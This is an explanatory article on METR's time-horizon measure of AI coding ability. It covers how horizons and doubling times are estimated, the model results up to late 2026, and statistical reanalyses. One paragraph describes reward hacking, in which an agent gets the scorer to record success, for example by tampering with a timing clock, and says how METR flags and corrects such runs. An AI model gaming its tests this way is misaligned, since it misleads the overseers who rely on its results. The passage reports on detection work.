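# Doubling times for AI coding ability: how they are estimated and what they imply for automating software projects

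## What the doubling time of AI coding ability measures

The doubling time of AI coding ability is the number of months it takes for the best AI systems to become able to complete programming tasks twice as long. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. If the best systems can handle one-hour tasks today and two-hour tasks six months from now, the doubling time is six months.

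The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) charted several years of AI models by the length of software task each could complete. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), enthusiasts cite the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, people worried about AI safety cite it as a warning, and some chief executives have changed strategy because of it. A steady doubling time is attractive because extending the line seems to show when AI will be able to complete much longer tasks, such as those that take a person a month.

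### Why test scores do not join into one trend

The usual way to measure AI is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks give a percentage score, which can't exceed 100. If the best model scores 20% on a new coding test and its successor scores 95% two years later, the test is then nearly useless for ranking newer models. Researchers call this saturation. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI evaluation, defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are near the ceiling and can no longer be distinguished statistically. Researchers then write a harder test, on which the best model might score 10%. Nobody knows how to convert points on one test into points on the other, so progress on the two tests can't be plotted as a single curve.

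The replacement tests also become too easy quickly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, describes tests that their makers meant to be hard for years but that models saturate within months. This severely limits forecasting because, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, nobody can predict the test scores of models several years away when tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet.

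One remedy is a capabilities index, a single score that statisticians fit to results on many benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the units of such an index are hard to interpret. An employer cannot tell from a ten-point rise what a model can now do.

METR addresses this problem by measuring how long people take to complete tasks. This puts a question that takes a programmer ten seconds and an assignment that takes eight hours on the same scale, even if no single model finds the first hard and the second feasible. Readers who have never seen the tasks can also understand a measure in hours.

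Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises it as a common currency for very different tasks, but also notes that AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and finish other work fast that would take people an extremely long time. The scale works best within one kind of work, such as software. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and some that it cannot. When a model solves nearly everything, the upper end of the estimate is a guess. METR has run into this problem, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

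### Agents, scaffolds and human time

METR tests agents, which are AI models that act in many steps using tools such as a terminal and a code editor. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its loop of actions. In the basic scaffold used by Kwa and colleagues, the model writes one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. In a more elaborate one, the model drafts a plan and six candidate commands and rates each command twice, and the scaffold executes the one with the highest average rating. Any measurement therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

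The human time of a task is how long a skilled person with little prior context takes to complete it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, called baseliners, to make timed attempts at the tasks. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

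Kwa and colleagues use "context" in the phrase "little prior context" to mean knowledge that experienced employees use in their work but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. Someone who maintains a program remembers its earlier bugs, knows where things are in the code, and can judge whether the employer would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A baseliner starts without any of this knowledge, so human time is similar to the time a new hire or a freelancer would need.

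A task suite is a fixed set of tasks. An agent's time horizon on a suite is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that the agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. Most work in this field uses the 50% horizon, and some uses the 80% horizon.

### From successes and failures to a horizon

Take an invented agent and an invented suite, with twenty tasks at each of six lengths and one attempt at each task.

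| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Successes out of 20 | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 20 | 100% | 98% |
| 8 minutes | 3 | 18 | 90% | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 13 | 65% | 69% |
| 2 h 8 min | 7 | 7 | 35% | 31% |
| 8 h 32 min | 9 | 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 34 h 8 min | 11 | 0 | 0% | 2% |

The agent succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and somewhere between 32 minutes and two hours its success rate passes through one half. To find the point, the analyst fits a smooth curve. A straight line through the percentages would soon drop below zero, so the line goes through the log-odds instead, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are 0 at a success rate of 50%, about 1.39 at 80%, and can take any value in either direction. The success curve is then

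log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(human time)

Here a represents how capable the agent is, and b measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Logistic regression finds the values of a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. For the table above, with human time in minutes, a = 4.8 and b = 0.8. With b at 0.8, each doubling of a task's length cuts the agent's odds of success to about 45% of what they were.

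At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so a = b · log₂(human time), and therefore

50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

With the invented numbers, this is 2^(4.8/0.8) = 2⁶ = 64 minutes. No task in the suite takes 64 minutes, so the figure comes entirely from the curve. For the 80% horizon, the analyst sets the log-odds to 1.39 and solves again: (4.8 − 1.39)/0.8 is about 4.3, which gives 19 minutes. The same agent's horizon therefore depends on the success rate required.

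Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon more generally. Let p(t) be the chance that the agent completes a task with human time t, for tasks of the kind in the suite, and suppose p(t) always falls as t grows. The horizon at success rate q is the t at which p(t) equals q. The logistic formula is one way to estimate p(t), and other curves can give different horizons from the same data.

A 50% horizon of 64 minutes could describe an agent that always solves half of the 64-minute tasks and never solves the rest, or one that solves each of them half the time. Agents usually fall between these two extremes, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Many employers would care more about a 99% horizon, but measuring one requires far more tasks and almost no faulty ones. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits that if 2% of the tasks are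 broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The second step adds release dates. Suppose the 64-minute agent is the latest of four, each the best available at its release.

| Month of release | 50% horizon | log₂ of minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 minutes | 3.00 |
| 6 | 20 minutes | 4.32 |
| 12 | 40 minutes | 5.32 |
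| 18 | 64 minutes | 6.00 |

On a base-2 logarithmic scale every doubling is one step up, whether from 8 to 16 minutes or from 8 to 16 hours. An ordinary least-squares line through the last column against the month of release has a slope of 0.167, meaning 0.167 doublings per month. Turned over, that is the number of months per doubling:

doubling time = 1/slope = 1/0.167 = 6 months

The points do not fall exactly on the line. At month 18, the line predicts 72 minutes, but the agent reached 64. The first step does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so the success curves do not build exponential growth into the result. If horizons grew by a constant number of minutes each month, the points in the second step would bend away from a straight line.

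An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If every human time in the suite were twice too long, every horizon would double, every value in the last column would rise by exactly 1, and the slope would stay the same. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy sample of tasks raises all the models' horizons together. An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it lengthens the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones, which changes the slope.

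To project the trend forward, count the doublings that remain and multiply:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Kwa and colleagues define a working month as 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. To reach that target, the hypothetical agent's horizon must grow from 64 minutes by a factor of 157. That takes 7.3 doublings, or about 44 months at six months each. If the present horizon were only 32 minutes, the agent would need one more doubling, for a total of 50 months. If the doubling time were twelve months, the wait would be more than seven years. A twofold error in the doubling time therefore changes the forecast far more than a twofold error in the present horizon, and its effect grows with the number of doublings remaining.

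The formula also holds only if the doubling time is constant. Under superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months and each later one were 10% shorter than the last, the same target would be about 32 months away.

### Two common misreadings

According to The Star, an article in MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Much of the confusion comes from the word "horizon", which suggests how long an AI can work before somebody has to step in. The hours on the scale are actually the time humans need for a task, and the calculation ignores the agent's own working time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in far less time. An agent that works for a long time also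 doesn't necessarily have a long horizon. If it solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR counts this as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could have shared out the problems. A task that is long in METR's sense is hard to divide this way. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

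The other misreading is that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate a working day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people kept writing them after AI reached hour-long tasks. The eight hours is how long a task takes a newcomer, and an employee who knows the code might need a fraction of that. The suite also covers only software, machine-learning and security tasks, which make up a small part of most jobs. The horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, but METR observes in its note on limits that some work is worth handing over only at 98% or more, especially where checking the result is hard. In the same note, METR warns against assuming that a doubled horizon doubles the share of work that AI can take over. Even if people have to intervene half as often, each intervention may take longer, since an agent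 that fails on harder work tends to fail in more complicated ways.

### Long tasks and software projects

A software project is weeks to years of connected work on a code base, and it includes deciding what to build, reviewing and integrating the pieces, and maintaining the result. In a benchmark task, someone has already chosen the goal, written it down and supplied the files, a program scores the answer, and the work ends before any maintenance. Kwa and colleagues add that, compared with real work, their tasks involve no other people or agents to coordinate or compete with, few limits on resources, little penalty for a single mistake, and an environment that changes only when the agent changes it. Lee notes that in a workplace the goal may shift during the work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. Benjamin Todd gives the example of putting up a shelf,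 which involves choosing the spot and the design, finding a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the work. A task called "install this shelf" would include hardly any of that.

The length of a project is also ambiguous in a way that a task's is not. Ten programmers who work for a year put in ten years of labour, but they do much of it in parallel, and the longest chain of steps that could not be divided among them may take far less time. Either figure could be compared with a time horizon, and the choice is a matter of judgement.

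Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect the gap to narrow at long horizons. New employees typically need about a month to learn enough to be useful, so an agent that could handle month-long tasks might pick up the missing context as an employee does. The task suite can't test this, because every task in it is self-contained. In its note, METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the agent could replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do the whole job with no feedback. None of METR's tasks include a person who responds to the agent, and METR concludes that the question has no right answer.

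## The main series: METR's timed software tasks, 2019 to 2026

METR's time horizon series uses three task suites. The first, TH1 (Time Horizon 1), comes from the March 2025 paper and has 170 tasks. METR replaced it in January 2026 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, and in November 2026 added TH2, which has much longer tasks. The estimated doubling time is six to seven months when the fit starts in 2019, and three to five and a half months when it starts in 2023 or 2024.

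### Where the tasks come from

TH1 combines three collections. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 very short tasks for the paper, each a single step of a kind programmers take many times a day. One is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands for the operating system). A person needs about three seconds to spot the file name that ends in ".sh". The oldest models in the series, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, fail at almost anything longer, so METR could not estimate a horizon for them without these tasks.

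Most of the other tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's own collection, whose tasks take from about a minute to more than a working day. One long task gives the agent a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent must make the program much faster by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, while keeping all of its functions. Kwa and colleagues report that a human specialist takes about eight hours.

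The third collection, RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), has seven machine-learning research problems, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. An agent can improve on the starting point by a little or a lot. The success curve uses only yes-or-no results, so METR sets a threshold score for each problem and counts anything above it as a success.

### Timing the baseliners

The baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those on software tasks have more experience than those on machine-learning or security tasks. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

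The time a task took people was a good predictor of whether agents could complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that the models of early 2025 solved almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes, and fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about four hours. If success had depended only weakly on human time, the fitted curve would have been nearly flat, and the point where it crosses 50% would have meant little.

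### Running the agents

METR first tests each new model on a small development set of tasks. Its staff use this set to choose a scaffold, sometimes a commercial one such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then score the model on a separate, larger test set, so that they don't tune the setup on the tasks used for scoring.

The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, each with a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The roughly one thousand runs could in theory finish in a day, but they usually take METR one to two weeks because its infrastructure breaks down or tasks need fixing.

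Six attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because later attempts repeated the first result on about two-thirds of these tasks, METR can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by running the existing ones more often.

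METR's staff also look for cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work as intended. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might tamper with the clock that times it. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. The staff also check whether the model had enough tokens, since an agent that runs out may fail at a task within its ability.

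### Weights and intervals

METR groups tasks that are variations on a single idea into families. If all tasks counted equally, a model that happened to be good at one large family would get too long a horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Each time, METR draws task families at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and runs within each task the same way, then fits the success curve to the resulting sample and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

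The interval therefore shows how much the horizon might have changed if METR had collected other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for an error that affects all the long tasks, such as consistently overestimating how long people need for them.

### The seven-month doubling time

The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The conference version by Kwa and colleagues uses OpenAI's later model o3 as its frontier example, at around 110 minutes. Both versions report that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend may have accelerated in 2024.

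A rough check using only two models gives nearly the same doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, according to a summary of the research, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The horizon grew from two seconds in February 2019 to 50 minutes in February 2025, a 1,500-fold increase. That is 10.6 doublings in 72 months, or one every 6.8 months.

Kwa and colleagues also tried fitting a straight line (the same number of minutes gained each month) and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Both fitted much worse than an exponential. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because its early part looks exponential and, until a slowdown appears, tiny changes in the data move the predicted ceiling enormously.

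METR kept adding models to TH1 until November 2025. With these included, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days (interval 162 to 223 days).

### How new tasks changed the trend

For TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the original paper and removed 15. It revised another 53, changing the task definition, the human time or both. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that made cheating easy. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, but it attributes only a small part of the changes in the results to the move.

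METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed substantial scaffold changes, and some had been far behind the best models even when new. METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its TH1.1 trend since 2019 uses their TH1 horizons.

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
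|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time since 2019 did not change, but the one since 2023 fell by about a fifth because the new task suite lowered the time horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of a later version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320.

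These revisions make the trend line steeper. On TH1, Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as that of the first GPT-4, or 5.7 doublings in the 32 months between their releases. On TH1.1, it was 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. The doubling time calculated from just these two models therefore falls from 5.6 months to 4.9, entirely because of the revisions.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The new doubling time since 2023 falls just within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This would be more reassuring if TH1.1 were an entirely new set of tasks, which the interval allows for. TH1.1 kept most of the old tasks, so the two suites should agree more closely than two independent ones.

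TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1. The extra tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. The top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. In TH1, six of the 14 had measured times.

Nguyen and Fithian have also questioned the statistics. They reanalyzed the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time.

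### Horizons of individual models

The table combines results from all three suites. The horizons shown with intervals, for models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, are the ones METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026. The rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and o1 come from Lee.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | | TH1 |
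| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | TH1.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | TH1.1 |
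| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours | | TH1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | | TH2 |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction changed some horizons, so figures from before and after that date don't match exactly. A month later, Lee put GPT-5's horizon at three hours.

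Progress looks less smooth at a success rate of 80%. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread that copied the figures from METR's report. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon had more than doubled, while the 80% horizon had risen by only two minutes.

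The difference comes from the steepness of the success curves. The further apart a model's two horizons are, the more slowly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. By these figures, each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by 43% for GPT-5 and 33% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was much better than GPT-5 at long tasks and about as reliable on half-hour tasks.

The 80% horizon soon caught up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates it from METR's chart at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026. That is nearly nine times Opus 4.5's first published figure, in about five months. METR considers the long-run trends at the two success rates very similar, but these three models suggest that they can diverge over a few months.

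### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. By the time METR published the report, its estimate for the best model had already passed eight hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. Lee notes that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But David Rein, a METR researcher, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy." The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours, less than the six implied for GPT-5.2, to 66 hours, more than a full working week.

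The interval is lopsided because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures to limit the estimate from above. With so few failures, the result of one task can change the estimate greatly. Suppose a suite's ten longest tasks each take 16 hours, and an agent succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks and seven of the ten long ones. A success curve through those two points reaches 50% at 49 hours, so the agent's horizon is about three times the length of the longest tasks. If the agent had solved six of the ten, its horizon would be 25 hours, and if it had solved eight, 189 hours. A single faulty task or undetected case of cheating could make this much difference.

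Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, partly because METR has more often guessed the human times of the longest tasks than measured them. These guesses are another source of noise, and they can change the doubling time a lot. With Lee's rounded figures, the horizon grew from three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to twelve for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is two doublings in six months. If the estimated times of the longest tasks were double the true times and Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours, there would have been only one doubling, and the doubling time would be six months instead of three. The same error would matter much less in a fit that starts in 2019, because it would remove only one doubling out of about fourteen.

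Claude Mythos Preview was even harder to measure. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of the model to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the model's result as roughly 16 hours, at that limit. TH1.1 could show that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the 2025 models, but not by how much.

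As of summer 2026, the series has gaps as well as wide intervals. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. METR has never promised to cover every important release, since each evaluation takes its staff at least a week or two.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. It covers public models' capabilities relevant to AI R&D, the research and engineering that improve AI models. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

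The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models. The length of the tasks that models can complete is still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

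A working week of about 40 hours is eight times Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours, or three doublings. At 3.6 months each, three doublings take just under eleven months, from late November 2025 to October 2026. The reported horizon and doubling time therefore fit the earlier TH1.1 reading, even though METR needed different tasks to measure the newer models.

The result was near the top of what Cotra, a member of METR's staff, had expected in January 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Growth at the average pace from 2019 to 2025 would have produced a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by then.

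The update's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, suggests that the faster pace of recent years has continued, but not that it has quickened further. It falls between the 131 days that TH1.1 gave for models since 2023 and the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. The original paper's seven months is an average over a period that starts in 2019, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that progress suddenly doubled in speed.

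Faisal reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates. Measuring them would be expensive. Three successful attempts at each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six years for one full-time employee, not counting failed attempts. An expert can estimate a task's length in far less time than it takes to do the task, but errors in these estimates directly affect the horizons calculated for the newest models. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore rests on weaker evidence about human times than the original seven-month one.

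Longer tasks also tend to be harder to score. A program can check whether code runs thirty times faster, but it can't reliably judge whether a research direction was a good choice. The update includes a few tasks that require this kind of judgment to score, and models still do worse than people on them. For one of these tasks, METR's staff had to score the agents' work themselves. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

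## Reanalyses of the same data: statistical choices and errors in human times

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, so outside researchers can recalculate the horizons under different assumptions. In these reanalyses, the doubling time has changed much less than the horizons of individual models. A reasonable change to the statistical method can cut a leading model's horizon by a third, and a consistent error in the human times could shift every horizon by more than a factor of two, but the doubling time over a given period usually changes by a tenth or less. Errors that grow with task length could change it more, and it depends heavily on which years the fit includes.

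### How human time relates to difficulty

METR's success curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty, whether from 2 to 4 minutes or from 2 to 4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on the results of 26 AI models on TH1.1's 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardized school tests, which works out how hard each question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the AI models are the students. The success curve becomes

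log-odds of success = a − b · f(log₂(human time))

where f converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f bend, as long as it never falls, and use the same f and the same b for all 26 models, so that only the ability a differs between them. In the fuller of their two versions, a task can also be harder or easier than its human time suggests.

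The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes them 3. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and would each take 23 months at one doubling every seven months.

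A flexible curve always fits old data better, so the two statisticians also tested its predictions. They left out a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. Both of their versions scored better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight and bent versions are nearly the same.

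On the flat stretch, a small change in ability produces a large change in minutes, which may be why METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when it revised the task suite. The difference affects any fit that starts in 2023. If GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, horizons doubled 7.5 times in the 35 months up to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or once every 4.7 months. If it was 8 minutes, they doubled once every 5.4 months.

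Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each leading model's ability a, rescaled to minutes, the points matched METR's horizons almost exactly. Ability has therefore risen along nearly the same straight line, whatever the exact relation between minutes and difficulty. They add that METR's method may actually be estimating this general ability, in which case its results are not strictly time horizons. Nothing guarantees that f stays straight for tasks longer than the suite's maximum of about 30 hours. If week-long tasks were barely more difficult than day-long ones, horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability.

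The flat stretch partly supports an older objection. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. They pointed out that the time people take to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time they take to answer a question depends on the reasoning involved and how well they know the subject. They considered GPT-4's four-minute figure arbitrary, because one could probably assemble two sets of such tasks, averaging 30 seconds and 20 minutes, on which GPT-4 would score 50%. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that something like this is true between 2 and 30 minutes, but they find that human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range of METR's tasks, from seconds to a day.

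That finding may not carry over to other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time and AI success were only weakly related when METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks. METR also notes that on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, models' success does not correlate with the price of a job, even though price ought to reflect the hours a job takes. METR has no explanation for this.

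### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared several timings of the same task. It estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true human time, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, a pseudonym, 29 November 2026) carries errors in the human times through to the final results. It allows for tasks with few timings, tasks with only an estimated time, and failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. But the horizons themselves would all shift by a factor of 2.3 if every human time were wrong in the same direction by as much as baseliners typically differ from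 one another.

Counting baseliners' failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A baseliner who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. METR deliberately left failed attempts out of its averages because baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons.

If the trend continues, the wait for a given horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. If the true present horizon is 2.3 times shorter than the estimate, reaching any target takes log₂(2.3), or about 1.2, more doublings. An error in the doubling time changes the entire wait by the same proportion. The table shows the months needed, starting from a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months, as in METR's November 2026 update.

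| Target horizon | As estimated | True horizon 2.3 times shorter | Doubling time 10% longer | Doubling time of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 11.7 | 8.2 | 14.4 |
| One working year | 20.3 | 24.7 | 22.4 | 39.5 |
| Ten working years | 32.3 | 36.6 | 35.5 | 62.8 |

The error in the horizon adds 4.3 months in every row, while the 10% error in the doubling time adds between one and three months. The doubling-time error would add more than the horizon error only for targets more than twelve doublings away, a 4,000-fold increase in the horizon. Both effects are small compared with the difference between using the recent doubling time and using the long-run one.

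Random errors in human times can also inflate the best models' horizons, which depend on the longest tasks. A task is more likely to be among the longest in the suite if its human time is an overestimate, so METR suspects that most of the longest times are too long. Capping all human times at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

METR also tried a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds increasing amounts of artificial error to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon if the times contained no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. METR cautions against relying on the number, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled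 it. Taken at face value, the correction lengthens the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 by about 9%, from 4.7 months to 5.1, which is similar to the largest change in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

Errors that grow with task length have little effect on the long-run doubling time because, as METR points out, the longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. They matter more over short periods. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that, with so few measured human times for the long tasks, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

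### Who the baseliners were

ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that can't be checked with the public data. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the five-minute ones, the second group would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks. Recent models' estimated horizons would then be half as long as they should be, while older models' would be about right. Correcting for this would add a doubling between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 and cut the doubling time calculated from those two models from 4.9 months to 4.3. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for this bias.

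Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that METR recruited its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional network. For HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts. The original paper used 286 successful ones, about three per HCAST task, and Witkin argues that nobody can generalize from three people in one social network to all software engineers. Witkin also finds it bizarre that METR paid baseliners by the hour, which rewards slow work.

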